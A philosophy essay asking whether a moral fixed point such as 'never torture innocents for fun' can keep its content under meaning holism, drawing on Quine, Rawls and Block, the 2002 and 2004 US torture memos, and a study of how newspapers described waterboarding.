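# Meaning holism and whether any moral fixed point can stay fixed

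## Moral fixed points and the holist view of meaning

A moral fixed point is a moral judgment that its holder means to keep however their other beliefs change. Many people would name one or two, perhaps that slavery is wrong or that nobody may torture a child for amusement. Meaning holism, a view in the philosophy of language, holds that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. This creates a difficulty for moral fixed points. If what a person means by "innocent" depends on everything else they believe, then someone who keeps a moral sentence while changing their mind about other things may end up using the same words to express a different judgment.

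### Provisional and permanent fixed points

Moral philosophers already use a modest kind of fixed point. The best-known account is in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), first published in 1971. Rawls observes that people feel sure of some answers, for example that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and much less sure of others, such as how a society should distribute wealth and authority. He calls the confident judgments "provisional fixed points" that any acceptable conception of justice must fit. A conception that fits them can then offer guidance on the less certain questions.

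These fixed points belong to a method called reflective equilibrium. A person starts from considered judgments, which are those they made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that would account for those judgments. The principles and judgments will usually conflict somewhere, and the person keeps revising one or the other until they agree. They may reject a principle because it conflicts with a strong conviction, but they may also give up the conviction. Rawls accepts that even the judgments people treat as fixed are liable to revision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* stresses that the usual form of the method has no room for unrevisable beliefs. Someone could follow the method faithfully through a moral conversion, say to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche, and give up most of the judgments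 they began with.

Other philosophers think that a few moral judgments have a firmer status. Pleasants (2015), in *If Killing Isn’t Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, argues for what he calls basic moral certainties, modelled on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about everyday certainties such as "this is my hand". His main example is the wrongness of killing an innocent person who threatens nobody, without special excuse or justification. Another is the wrongness of inflicting pain without warrant. He thinks nobody can sensibly doubt or justify these certainties. He quotes philosophers who explain that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future. He grants that what they say is true, but reports that audiences tend to laugh when he reads the explanations aloud. The laughter is weak evidence for his theory, but it does suggest that such reasons are not why people believe killing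 is wrong.

Deininger and Grimm (2024), in *Certainties and the Bedrock of Moral Reasoning*, agree that moral justification ends somewhere, but they deny that it ends, in the strictest sense, in a judgment with definite content. Even "slavery is unjust" has an intelligible opposite, since Americans in the 1830s defended slavery with arguments that a reader today can follow and find repugnant. Deininger and Grimm instead place beyond all doubt the rule of thinking that equals deserve equal treatment. In their example, children expect equal slices of a birthday cake, but the parent cutting it may give the birthday child a bigger one by treating that child as a special case. The rule holds in both cases, partly because it does not specify who counts as an equal.

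A person can adopt a moral fixed point without taking sides in that dispute, because they need only intend never to give the judgment up, whether or not doubting it would make sense. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau make the stronger claim that moral fixed points are true in virtue of the concepts they contain.

The rule "never torture innocents for fun" (the torture rule, for short) is about as safe a candidate for a moral fixed point as anyone could pick, largely because of its wording. "Innocents" excludes punishment, and "for fun" excludes the interrogator who hopes to find a bomb, which leaves a case that almost nobody would defend. But the rule then depends heavily on how those words are understood. Someone who changes their mind about who is innocent, or about what counts as torture, may apply the rule differently without disputing it.

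### What a person keeps in keeping a rule

Keeping the torture rule could mean keeping a sentence, a proposition or a set of concepts. The sentence is the string of English words "never torture innocents for fun". The proposition is what the sentence expresses, that torturing innocents for fun is always wrong. A German speaker who accepts a translation accepts a different sentence but the same proposition. (Strictly speaking, the rule is a command, and commands are neither true nor false, so the proposition belongs to the matching statement.) Concepts are the ideas that make up the proposition, such as the concept of an innocent, which a small child may lack even if they can pronounce the word.

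The reference of a word is the thing, kind or property in the world that it picks out, so the reference of "torture" is a certain kind of act. Finally, the forbidden set is the set of acts that the rule actually forbids, given what its words pick out. It includes a gang burning a kidnapped stranger for amusement, but not a field surgeon amputating a leg without anaesthetic, however much it hurts.

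Two phrases can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in meaning. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which perhaps apply to all the same animals. The same can happen with rules. Suppose the innocent people in some town happened to be exactly the left-handed people. A rule against torturing innocents for fun and a rule against torturing left-handers for fun would rule out the same acts there. They would still be different rules, because if a left-hander robbed a bank, only the second would still forbid torturing him for fun.

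The opposite case matters more for a moral fixed point: the same sentence can forbid different acts if its words come to refer to different things. Quine remarks that "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if "killed" happened to mean "begat", even though Brutus had done nothing different. Likewise, if English speakers came to use "innocents" only for members of their own religion, they could go on reciting the torture rule while it ruled out fewer acts. That change is crude and easy to spot, but subtler ones become possible if meaning depends on belief in the way holists suppose.

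### The web of belief

The holist view of meaning owes much to a picture of belief in the same essay. Quine argues there that experience counts for or against our statements about the world as a body, rather than one statement at a time. He compares human knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges, and also to a field of force. The image that became standard is the web of belief, in which a person's beliefs form one connected system. Beliefs such as that there are brick houses on Elm Street lie near the edge, while theoretical physics and logic lie further in. A belief's distance from the edge reflects only how likely people are, in practice, to revise it when experience surprises them.

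Suppose someone believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, then walks down it and sees only wooden ones. They have to revise some belief. The natural choice is to drop the belief about brick houses, but they could instead decide that they have taken a wrong turning, that the brick is behind wooden cladding or, at the extreme, that they are hallucinating. Each choice requires further changes, because beliefs are logically connected, and the experience alone doesn't settle which choice to make. Quine concludes that a person can hold any statement true whatever happens, given drastic enough adjustments elsewhere, and that no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic.

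Quine's examples run from geography and history to atomic physics, mathematics and logic. He doesn't list moral beliefs, but reflective equilibrium treats them in much the same way. Its wide form also brings in non-moral theories, such as theories of what makes someone the same person over time. If moral beliefs belong in the web of belief, both of Quine's conclusions apply to the rule against torture. No experience could force a person to give it up, but nothing protects it from revision either, and it stays only because its holder keeps choosing to adjust something else. These adjustments cause trouble, because each time the holder saves the sentence by changing the beliefs around it, a holist about meaning will ask whether those beliefs were part of what the sentence meant.

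### From testing to meaning

The web of belief is mainly a picture of confirmation holism, the view that evidence from experience tests beliefs together, not singly. Meaning holism concerns what words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines it strictly as the view that the things that determine the meanings of our terms are so tightly connected that if one term changes its meaning, all the others do too.

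Confirmation holism doesn't by itself imply meaning holism, though it is easy to slide from one to the other. An example from the same entry shows the gap. A person learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo. Suppose she had believed there were three, and a sign at the gate gives the number as four. The sign counts against her belief only if she also assumes that it is up to date, that it covers the whole zoo, and that whoever painted it could count. She could reject any of these assumptions and stay with three, so confirmation holism is true of this case. But nothing in the case gives any reason to think that the word "elephant" changes its meaning for her once she settles on four. A meaning holist may insist that it does, very slightly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that an incredulous stare is hardly a knockdown argument. The holist needs a premise about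 meaning to reach that conclusion, though, and facts about testing don't supply one.

The traditional premise is verificationism, the logical positivists' doctrine that the meaning of a statement is its method of confirmation. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, sets out how this combines with holism about confirmation. If meaning is confirmation, and experience confirms a statement only together with many others, then a statement has its meaning only together with many others. Morrison, in *Evidential Holism*, points out that full meaning holism follows only if every test involves the whole of science. If a test involves a smaller body of theory, the meaning of a statement depends only on that body. Quine himself later retreated from "the whole of science" to "more modest chunks".

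Verificationism has many critics, and it suits moral language especially badly because the torture rule appears to predict no observations. A holist about moral words will therefore want a different argument. One is based on how people learn words. Block notes that students of Newtonian physics learn "force" and "mass" together while learning to solve problems, rather than from definitions in words they already understand. Another is based on inference. If a word's meaning lies in the inferences people draw with it, each word is soon connected to many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a chain from "squirrel" through "animal" and "koala" to "Australia". Moral words have many such links. "Innocent" leads to "guilty", "guilty" to "responsible", and "responsible" to a person's views on free will, childhood and mental illness.

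Atomism and molecularism both deny that a change in one word's meaning must change the meaning of every other word. Atomists hold that each word's meaning is independent of every other word's, and they usually look for some causal connection between a word and the things it applies to. Molecularists hold that a word's meaning depends on a small, privileged set of other words or inferences. They might say that "kill" depends on "cause" and "die", or that "chase" means "try to catch", and that people's other beliefs about killing or chasing don't affect the meaning. Molecularists need to explain which inferences belong to the privileged set, and Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact makes that hard to do.

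The three views differ if a person who holds the torture rule becomes convinced that nobody has free will. An atomist will say that "innocent" means what it meant before. A molecularist will say that its meaning has changed only if free will figures in the small set for "innocent". A strict holist will say that the meaning has changed, and that learning something about elephants would also have changed it.

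A version of the same problem has already come up in the debate over moral certainty. Robert Brice objects that societies differ over what counts as "innocent" and as "a person", and concludes that the wrongness of killing innocent people is not a universal certainty. Pleasants replies that all societies share the certainty but allow different exceptions to it. Both descriptions fit many of the same historical facts. If Brice is right, two societies could accept the same words and protect different people. The same might be true of one person over time, which raises the question of whether someone could accept the sentence "killing innocent people is wrong" through every revision of their beliefs and yet lose the prohibition it once expressed.

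## The argument that revising other beliefs changes the rule

A short argument seems to show that this loss is possible, and even that it happens all the time. The argument uses a word's inferential role, the pattern of inferences a person is disposed to make with the word. It applies to the torture rule as follows.

1. Some of the inferences a person makes with a word belong to its meaning.
2. No principled line separates those inferences from the others she makes with it.
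3. So all of them belong to its meaning.
4. Revising any belief changes some of her inferences.
5. So the torture rule changes its meaning whenever her web of belief changes.

The general argument is well known in philosophy of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* credits a version of the first three steps to Michael Devitt, a critic of holism. The last two steps express the usual complaint about holism, that it leaves no difference between changing one's beliefs and changing one's meanings. The version about a moral rule is a reconstruction from this literature, which uses words like "bachelor", "elephant" and "gold" as examples. Metaethics has a related problem, though it involves two people rather than one person over time, as the torture rule does. If the content of a moral sentence depends on context, two people who seem to disagree may both be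 right. Loveall tries to solve this problem in *Metaethical Contextualism and the Problem of Disagreement*.

### Why some inferences belong to meaning

Someone who calls a man a bachelor and then asks how long he has been married probably doesn't know what "bachelor" means. Someone who insists that a woman is innocent of a theft she knowingly committed seems to misunderstand "innocent" in the same way. Reference alone doesn't explain what such people lack. "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" name the same planet, but a person who doesn't know this will draw different conclusions from sentences containing them, and it is natural to attribute the difference in meaning to these inferences.

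Atomists reject the first premise and explain the meaning of a word by what causes people to use it. They then have to explain mistakes. If small dogs at dusk often cause a person to say "cat", something must prevent the word from meaning "cat or small dog at dusk". Henry Jackman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meaning holism, finds no agreement among atomists about what that is. Words such as "unless" and "of" are even harder to explain, because there is nothing to point at, and the torture rule begins with "never", which seems to be another such word. Atomists can reply that theories built on reference have done much better than their rivals at explaining how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. The first premise is therefore plausible, but a person could reasonably reject it.

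### Quine's case against a principled line

If an inference is part of a word's meaning, the corresponding statement ought to be true because of meaning alone. Philosophers call such statements analytic, and they call a statement synthetic if its truth also depends on how the world is. "No bachelor is married" looks analytic, while "no bachelor is nine feet tall" looks synthetic. Quine argues in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that nobody has explained the difference.

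Quine accepts that "no unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic, because it stays true whatever "man" and "married" mean. "No bachelor is married" becomes that truth if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor". But the replacement is legitimate only if the two are synonyms, so Quine needs an account of synonymy, and he examines the candidates.

Definitions don't explain what makes a statement analytic. A dictionary writer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two as synonyms. The exception is a definition that introduces a new abbreviation. Another proposal is that synonyms are expressions that can replace each other in any sentence without making a true sentence false. But in a simple enough language, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass that test if they apply to the same animals. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language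 would separate them, since a creature with a heart doesn't have to have a kidney. The test then needs a sense of "necessarily" that covers only analytic statements, so using it to explain analyticity is circular.

Logicians sometimes write down "semantical rules" for an artificial language and count as analytic whatever is true according to them. Quine replies that such a list picks out some of the language's truths, and that only its heading makes them rules of meaning. He compares asking which truths are basic to asking which points in Ohio are starting points, which has no answer until someone plans a journey. The last proposal, based on confirmation, is that two statements are synonymous if the same experiences would support them, but this fails if experience supports statements only in groups.

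The word "innocent" illustrates the difficulty. "An innocent person did not commit the offence" sounds like part of a definition. "Newborn babies are innocent" sounds more like a belief about babies, though most people would suspect that anyone who denied it had misunderstood the word. Christians who believe in original sin have denied it, and it is hard to say whether they disagreed with other people about babies or used "innocent" differently.

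Quine rejects proposals one at a time, so he can't rule out a better one. Many philosophers now think there is one. Grice and Strawson, and later Chalmers, have defended ways of telling a change in meaning from a change in belief.

### From some inferences to all of them

Even if Quine is right that no principled line separates the inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that don't, it doesn't follow that every inference belongs to it. Block calls that step fallacious. No principled line separates bald men from other men by the number of their hairs, yet nobody concludes that all men are bald. Similarly, the inference from "innocent" to "did not do it" might clearly belong to the meaning of "innocent" and the inference to "was surprised to be arrested" clearly not, with doubtful cases in between.

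A follower of Quine can answer that baldness is the wrong comparison. People know that baldness depends on hair, and they agree about the clear cases. Quine can't decide whether "everything green is extended" is analytic. He understands "green" and "extended" well enough, so he blames the word "analytic", and he denies that its trouble is vagueness. If he is right, "analytic" doesn't have even a blurred boundary, because nobody has explained what distinction the word marks.

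But this answer threatens the first premise. Block points out that if only analytic inferences can belong to meaning, and no inference is analytic, then no inference belongs to meaning, which undermines holism as much as molecularism. Block avoids this by saying that an inference can help make up a word's meaning without being analytic. But a holist who says this can no longer use Quine's attack on analyticity to show that no line separates the inferences that make up meaning from the rest, so the second premise needs a new defence.

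Holists therefore do better to argue for the third step directly. The quickest way is to declare that a word's meaning is its inferential role. Block also describes an argument from learning, due to Hilary Putnam and himself. Twins grow up in separate communities, one of which uses the word "grug" for beer and the other for whisky. At ten the twins are exactly alike inside, so the word has the same narrow content (content that depends only on what is inside the thinker) for both of them. By twelve they have picked up what teenagers normally know, and one knows that grug is beer while the other knows that it is whisky. If the narrow contents now differ, ordinary information must have changed at least one of them. Devitt has disputed the argument, and even if it works, it shows only that learning about grug can change the content of "grug", not that it changes the content of "innocent".

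### How a change is supposed to spread

The fourth premise is the least controversial. A juror who believes that the defendant spent the night in Paris infers that he is innocent of a burglary in London. When she learns that he forged the train ticket, she stops making that inference.

Most beliefs have no such direct connection with the torture rule, and the conclusion covers them only if changes in meaning spread from word to word. Holists have a reason to think they do. If "responsible" changes its meaning, an inference from "innocent" to "responsible" becomes a different inference, so "innocent" changes too, and then so do the other words connected to it by inference. These chains can be short, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also counts negative inferences, such as the one from "is a squirrel" to "is not a building". By that standard, "torture" is directly connected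 to "elephant", because no act of torture is an elephant.

### What determines meaning and what meaning is

The phrase "belong to its meaning" is ambiguous. An inference might be part of a word's meaning, or it might only help determine that meaning. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, illustrates the difference with a student's final grade. The grade depends on all the homework, quizzes and exams, but a slightly better score on one quiz usually will not change it. Similarly, all of a person's beliefs might help determine what she means by "innocent", although most changes in those beliefs would not change what she means.

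This kind of holist treats meaning as a function of a person's beliefs. Every revision changes meaning only if that function is one-to-one, so that two different sets of beliefs never produce the same meaning. Objections to atomism and molecularism don't establish this, since they show at most that the things that determine the meanings of different words are connected. The stronger claim does follow if meaning is identical to inferential role, because a different role is then a different meaning, but the whole argument then depends on that identification.

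Jackman has a rival account of how the function might work. Roughly, a speaker's words refer to whatever would make most of her beliefs true, with central beliefs counting for more than peripheral ones. If she finds that her favourite mug is in the study, not the kitchen, the same objects still best fit her beliefs about mugs, so "mug" still refers to mugs. Similarly, when the juror decides that one defendant was guilty after all, her beliefs about innocence as a whole will almost certainly fit the same people as before, apart from that defendant, who never belonged among them.

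This account doesn't guarantee that "innocent" will keep its meaning. Jackman allows that enough small changes can occasionally add up to a change in what a word means, and someone who completely revised her views about guilt and responsibility might reach that point. Some revisions, but not all, would then put the torture rule at risk, which is a much weaker conclusion than step 5.

### A new meaning with the same prohibition

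Even if every new belief changed the meaning of the torture rule, the rule might still forbid the same acts. Suppose someone who holds the rule learns that pain travels along particular nerve fibres. She can now infer that torture excites those fibres, so a strict holist will say that "torture" has changed meaning for her, but she would still apply the word to the same acts.

Some holists build this possibility into their theory. On the two-factor view that Block has defended, meaning has a holistic internal part and a non-holistic referential part. The internal part of "torture" could change every day while the rule still forbade the same acts. Showing that the rule forbids different acts requires a further premise, that the change in inferential role has changed what the words refer to. That premise is plausible for some changes in belief about who counts as innocent but not for the discovery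 about nerves, and the five steps don't distinguish the two cases.

### Whether the argument proves too much

If every new belief alters the torture rule, then learning a new bus timetable alters it. The rule will have changed thousands of times since its holder adopted it, so she never had a settled judgment that a change of moral outlook could disturb. The argument doesn't support the worry that giving up belief in free will might empty the rule of its content, because it applies equally to learning the timetable.

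The strict view also conflicts with how people ordinarily change their minds and reason. Block imagines a person who accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. On the strict view, the sentence no longer means what it did when she accepted it, so she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Nor could she validly reason her way to a new belief, because gaining it would change the meanings of her words between the premises and the conclusion. The same problem applies to the five-step argument. Anyone it persuaded would gain a new belief, so "meaning" in step 5 would no longer mean what it did in step 1.

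Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, argues that the most extreme version of holism about belief contradicts itself. By his test, two beliefs are different only if a person could have one without the other. Extreme holism says that any change in one belief changes all the rest, so nobody could have one of their beliefs without having all of them. Each person would then have only one belief, which contradicts the holist's starting claim that each person has many. A holist might try to tell beliefs apart by their functional roles, meaning what they do in a person's thinking, but Ludwig replies that roles fine enough to match ordinary beliefs would reintroduce his test. He also doubts that anyone has seriously held this extreme view, and his argument doesn't apply to Jackman's moderate holism, which lets a person change one belief and keep the others.

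A determined holist could accept that, strictly speaking, nobody ever keeps a rule or changes their mind. She would still have trouble saying that the new rule forbids less than the old one, which is what the holder of a moral fixed point fears most. She needs a measure common to both rules. She can't count the inferences they share, because on her view the words in those inferences have changed their meanings too. Many holists appeal to similarity of meaning, but that also requires a common measure. She could compare the acts that each rule forbids, but only if she described them in words that refer to the same things throughout, and she would then have to admit that reference doesn't shift with every change in inferential role.

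### How much of the argument is Quine's

Quine provided the web of belief and the attack on analyticity, but he would not have put the argument in this form. He distrusted meanings as such, and *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* already suggests that philosophers might do without them. *Epistemology Naturalized* (Quine 1969) starts from verificationism and confirmation holism, as the traditional argument for meaning holism does, but reaches a different conclusion. Suppose a linguist translates an English theory into Arunta, an Australian language. Several translations might preserve everything the theory predicts while differing greatly on individual sentences, because an odd translation of one sentence can compensate for an odd translation of another. Quine concludes that nothing makes one translation of a theoretical sentence right and another wrong, and that there is no general notion of the proposition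 a sentence expresses.

Quine's reasoning threatens moral fixed points in a different way from the five-step argument, in which each revision replaces the rule's meaning with a new one. If his reasoning extends to moral sentences, there may be no fact about whether the rule a person accepts today means the same as the one she accepted ten years ago. Neither she nor a critic could then be sure whether she had kept the rule.

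Quine's later retreat from the whole of science to chunks of theory also weakens the argument. If a word's meaning depended only on its chunk, revisions outside the chunk containing "innocent" would not change what that word means. Verhaegh, in *Quine’s ‘Needlessly Strong’ Holism*, argues that the retreat was a change of emphasis and that Quine never thought the stronger claim false. Quine still allowed that the stronger claim was true "in a legalistic sort of way", because someone faced with a failed prediction could always revise the logic or language that all the chunks share. Verhaegh's account of what Quine believed is persuasive, but it also suggests that Quine saw little use in the version of holism that the fifth step needs.

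Another of his later views bears on the second premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, he came to call a sentence analytic for a speaker who learned that it was true by learning to use its words. "Bachelors are unmarried" presumably qualifies, and "innocent people did not do it" might. He also accepted that some revisions of belief change meanings and others don't, though he thought this distinction made no difference to how people justify their beliefs. A person can have the same kinds of reasons for giving up an analytic sentence as for giving up any other, so even a moral rule that was analytic in this sense would be open to revision.

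Quine's most helpful remark for someone with a moral fixed point seems to be that any statement can be held true come what may. But Becker (2001) argues in *Understanding Quine's Famous 'Statement'* that the remark has to be read as implying that the words in the statement change their meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that this reading would make the remark trivial. An example from Adolf Grünbaum, which Verhaegh recounts, shows why. However many people drink buttermilk safely, someone can go on saying "ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans" if they start using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Becker accepts that the remark is trivial, because he thinks no other reading fits Quine's rejection of analyticity. Quine likewise wrote to Grünbaum in 1962 that he was not concerned to avoid "the trivial extreme of sustaining a law by changing a meaning", because he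 doubted that meaning and fact could be separated.

If Becker is right, Quine's remark guarantees only that a person can keep the words of the torture rule, as someone can keep the sentence about buttermilk, and not that they can keep the prohibition. But redefining "buttermilk" is a desperate measure, and Becker's reading gives no reason to think that ordinary revisions also change what words mean, even slightly. Whether a particular revision changes the rule depends on whether the person would afterwards count different people as innocent or different acts as torture.

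## What the rule forbids before and after a revision

A few revisions can replace most of what the torture rule forbids while its holder goes on accepting the sentence. Suppose a woman called Anna holds the rule, and consider six acts:

- (a) burning a captive for amusement
- (b) waterboarding a captive for amusement
- (c) depriving a captive of sleep for amusement
- (d) burning a captive from a despised group for amusement
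- (e) burning a dog for amusement
- (f) waterboarding a captive for information

None of the captives has done anything wrong. Waterboarding means making someone feel that he is drowning, often by pouring water over a cloth on his face. Anna starts with ordinary beliefs and uses "innocents" only for people. She then makes three revisions, keeping the earlier ones each time.

| Anna's beliefs | Acts she takes the rule to forbid |
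|---|---|
| Ordinary beliefs | a, b, c, d |
| "Torture" requires pain like that of organ failure | a, d |
| Guilt passes to every member of a guilty group | a |
| Animals count as innocents | a, e |

The rule forbids an act only if the act is torture, the victim is innocent and the torturer does it for fun. If Anna raises the standard of pain for torture, the rule no longer forbids waterboarding or sleep deprivation for fun, because waterboarding terrifies and sleep deprivation exhausts without causing that kind of pain. If she accepts inherited guilt and holds the despised group responsible for some old crime, the rule no longer protects the captive from that group, who no longer counts as innocent. If she counts animals as innocents, the rule also protects the dog. It never forbids waterboarding for information, because nobody does that for fun, so Anna would need another rule to condemn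 it.

She may be badly mistaken in thinking that waterboarding isn't torture, that guilt is hereditary and that dogs are innocent, but at no stage do her beliefs contradict each other or the torture rule. Yet her first and last lists have only one act in common, burning a captive for amusement. Clear cases like this look like promising anchors for a rule because she still condemns the act after all her revisions. But if she checked her rule against that case alone, she would miss every other change to the list.

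The table shows only what Anna takes the rule to forbid. The actual forbidden set may not have moved at all.

### Three explanations of a changed verdict

When Anna stops condemning waterboarding for amusement, she may have changed a factual belief, perhaps after reading that it causes only a moment's discomfort. In that case, she still means the same thing by "torture", and if what she read is false, the rule still forbids waterboarding for amusement, though she doesn't realise it.

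She may instead have misapplied the word. Suppose she knows how waterboarding feels and still uses "torture" to mean the infliction of extreme suffering, but someone persuades her that waterboarding can't be torture because it leaves no marks. Since marks were never part of what she meant, she has made a mistake by her own standard, like someone who knows what a prime number is but calls 91 prime, forgetting that it is 7 times 13.

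The remaining explanation is that Anna has changed what she means by "torture". She now uses the word only for pain like that of organ failure. Her sentence "waterboarding isn't torture" may be true in that sense, and the rule she expresses with the old words now forbids fewer acts.

One way to tell these apart is to ask what would persuade her to use the word again. If she was wrong about the facts, a survivor's description might be enough. If she misapplied the word, someone could remind her that she calls electric shocks torture even when they leave no marks. If she changed its meaning, she could accept both points and still withhold the word. The test is imperfect, since stubborn people also resist evidence about facts, and Anna might insist that she has discovered what torture really is. A follower of Quine would add that there may be no fact about whether she changed her belief or what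 she means by the word.

The same explanations apply to the captive from the despised group. Anna may believe a false report that he and everyone else in the group took part in a massacre. She may think that only wrongdoers are guilty but let hatred guide her, so that she has no answer when someone asks what he did. Or she may now use "guilty" to cover the children of wrongdoers, much as "royal" covers the children of kings. In an awkward intermediate case, she has meant "deserving blame" by "guilty" all along but comes to believe that people deserve blame for what their ancestors did. This seems to be a change of belief, but the belief is a moral one that no report about the captive would settle.

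The example of the dog shows that a revision can also correct an earlier mistake. Anna may always have meant "beings that can suffer and have done no harm" by "innocents", and left out dogs because she thought they felt nothing. She may have known that they feel pain but never thought of applying the word to them. Or the word may have covered only people until she widened it. Many people who hold the rule would welcome the inclusion of dogs whichever explanation is right, so a moral fixed point whose application never changed would have drawbacks as well as benefits.

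Holism is needed for the claim that revising beliefs about other matters changed the meaning of "torture" or "innocent" without anyone redefining the word. It isn't needed to account for false beliefs or misapplied words, which an atomist can also accept. Even a change in meaning doesn't establish holism, because anyone can decide to use a word in a new way, and a molecularist expects a word's meaning to change when one of its privileged inferences does.

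On all three explanations, Anna would let a guard waterboard the captive for amusement and believe she was keeping her rule, so which explanation is right matters little to the captive. It does matter to someone who wants to change her mind, because evidence about waterboarding will not help if she no longer uses "torture" for extreme suffering in general.

### Which words are most exposed

"Torture" is the word most open to a change of meaning. Pain comes in degrees, and the sentence doesn't specify how much is enough, or whether terror and exhaustion count without much pain. A person can therefore adopt a stricter definition without seeming to abandon the word, and a slightly higher threshold may exclude a whole class of practices. Factual beliefs also affect what the sentence forbids, but people who have undergone a practice can usually correct mistakes about how much it hurts.

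"Innocent" is the word most open to changed beliefs about facts. Whether someone is innocent depends on what he did, and most people have to take somebody else's word for that. A rumour or a forged document can put a captive outside the rule's protection even though the word's meaning hasn't changed. Theories of responsibility also affect who counts as innocent. Someone who becomes convinced that nobody has free will may conclude that everyone is innocent, including convicted murderers, so that the rule protects more people than before. Or she may decide that "innocent" makes sense only for people who could have been guilty, in which case the rule protects nobody.

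The main danger with "for fun" is that people will misapply it. The phrase concerns a motive, and the person best placed to know the motive often has the most reason to disguise it. A guard who enjoys burning a captive may tell himself that he is keeping order. His theory of fun hasn't changed, and he would see through the same excuse from another guard. Mixed motives make this self-deception easier. If Anna reads "for fun" as "only for fun", any further purpose exempts an act from the rule, and most cruel people can think of such a purpose.

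"Wrong" belongs to the statement that goes with the rule, that torturing innocents for fun is always wrong. It doesn't help select the acts, so Anna could change her use of it and still have the same list. As long as she accepts the statement, she must call every act on that list wrong. New facts and careless application can't change that, but the word could come to mean something weaker. If she came to use "wrong" like "impolite", she would still condemn torture in the same words but no longer see much reason to prevent it. Going through cases would be less likely to reveal a changed meaning for "wrong" than for the other three expressions, because all her verdicts would sound the same.

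### The 2002 definition of torture

Anna's first revision is close to one that government lawyers made. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002) is a US Justice Department memo to Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, about the federal law against torture outside the United States. That law defines torture as an act by someone with official authority that is specifically intended to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a person in their custody. The lawyers concluded that physical pain is severe enough only if it matches the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They also concluded that mental suffering had to involve psychological harm lasting months or even years.

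The lawyers reached the physical standard in stages. The law doesn't define "severe", so they began with dictionaries, which describe severe pain as hard to endure. They then found the phrase "severe pain" in federal statutes about health benefits. Those statutes define a medical emergency by symptoms, including severe pain, that would lead a sensible person to expect grave danger to health, bodily functions or organs without immediate treatment. The lawyers admitted that the subject was quite different, but they inferred that pain must reach the level associated with such damage to amount to torture.

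The inference is weak because the health statutes treat severe pain as a possible sign of danger and don't measure its severity by the danger. Someone with severe abdominal pain should go to hospital because it might be appendicitis, but the pain is no less severe if the cause turns out to be harmless. Organ failure is also a poor measure of pain, since kidneys can fail with hardly any pain.

The Office of Legal Counsel also treated "pain or suffering" as a single idea, which makes it harder to count waterboarding or sleep deprivation as torture if the victim suffers without much pain. Under its narrow reading of "specifically intended", an official who knows that he will cause severe pain lacks the required intent if causing pain isn't his objective. The lawyers borrowed the Supreme Court's example of a man who robbed a bank at gunpoint and then waited to be arrested, because he wanted to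 return to prison for alcoholism treatment. He meant to take the money but not to keep it. They added that a jury would probably infer intent from an official's knowledge anyway. If Anna read "for fun" in this way, she could excuse a guard whose aim was obedience, even if he enjoyed obtaining it.

The lawyers didn't reject the prohibition. In a letter to Gonzales on the same day, the Office of Legal Counsel (2002) argued that when the United States joined the treaty, it had "simply accepted" the international ban on torture while clarifying its "scope and meaning". The treaty lists purposes such as obtaining information, punishment and intimidation, and it requires a public official to be involved. Read strictly, it doesn't cover a private gang burning a stranger for amusement, though that is one of the clearest cases under the torture rule.

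The department withdrew the memo in 2004. Its replacement, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), rejects the comparison with organ failure and accepts that severe physical suffering can be distinct from severe physical pain. But the lawyers added in a footnote that they had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe the new standards would change any of the conclusions. Either the practices fell short of torture even under the broader definition, or the definitions influenced the verdicts less than the memos suggested.

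Another footnote in the 2004 memo shows how much can depend on the choice of dictionary. *Black's Law Dictionary* includes pain inflicted for "sadistic pleasure" in its definition of torture, whereas *Webster's Third* describes torture as intense pain inflicted "to punish or coerce someone". Taken literally, the *Webster's* definition would leave the torture rule with nothing to forbid, since no act done purely for fun would be torture. Dictionary writers describe typical uses and presumably didn't intend this, but it is still uncomfortable that relying on a dictionary definition could have this result.

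### Waterboarding in the newspapers

*Torture at Times* (2010), a student project at Harvard, examined whether journalists had changed how they used the word "torture". Desai, Pineda and colleagues searched the archives of the four US newspapers with the highest daily circulation for "waterboarding" and older names such as "water cure". They got 14,589 results and kept 668 articles that discussed the practice itself. They left out reviews and readers' letters because they wanted to know how the newspapers themselves described waterboarding. An article counted as calling it torture if the writer used the word or strongly implied it, but not if the writer only quoted someone else. Independent coders who checked samples agreed with the original coding at least 80% of the time in each category, and usually more.

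*The New York Times* called waterboarding torture, or implied that it was, in 44 of 54 news articles from 1931 to 1999, but in only 2 of 143 from 2002 to 2008. The *Los Angeles Times* did so in 26 of 27 articles from 1935 to 2001 and in 3 of 63 from 2006 to 2008. Reporters increasingly used milder words, usually "harsh" at *The New York Times*.

Desai and colleagues' own figures don't support their description of this as a break with nearly a century of consensus. From 1901 to 1925, a period that includes the American use of the "water cure" on Filipinos, only 10 of 84 articles in *The New York Times* called the practice torture. Who was responsible seems to matter at least as much as the date. Over the whole period, the newspaper used or implied the word in 28 of 33 articles about waterboarding by other countries and in 16 of 208 about waterboarding by the United States. Of those 208 articles,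 133 concerned the war on terror, and only one of these called it torture. That leaves 15 of 75 for other American cases, still far below the rate for foreign ones.

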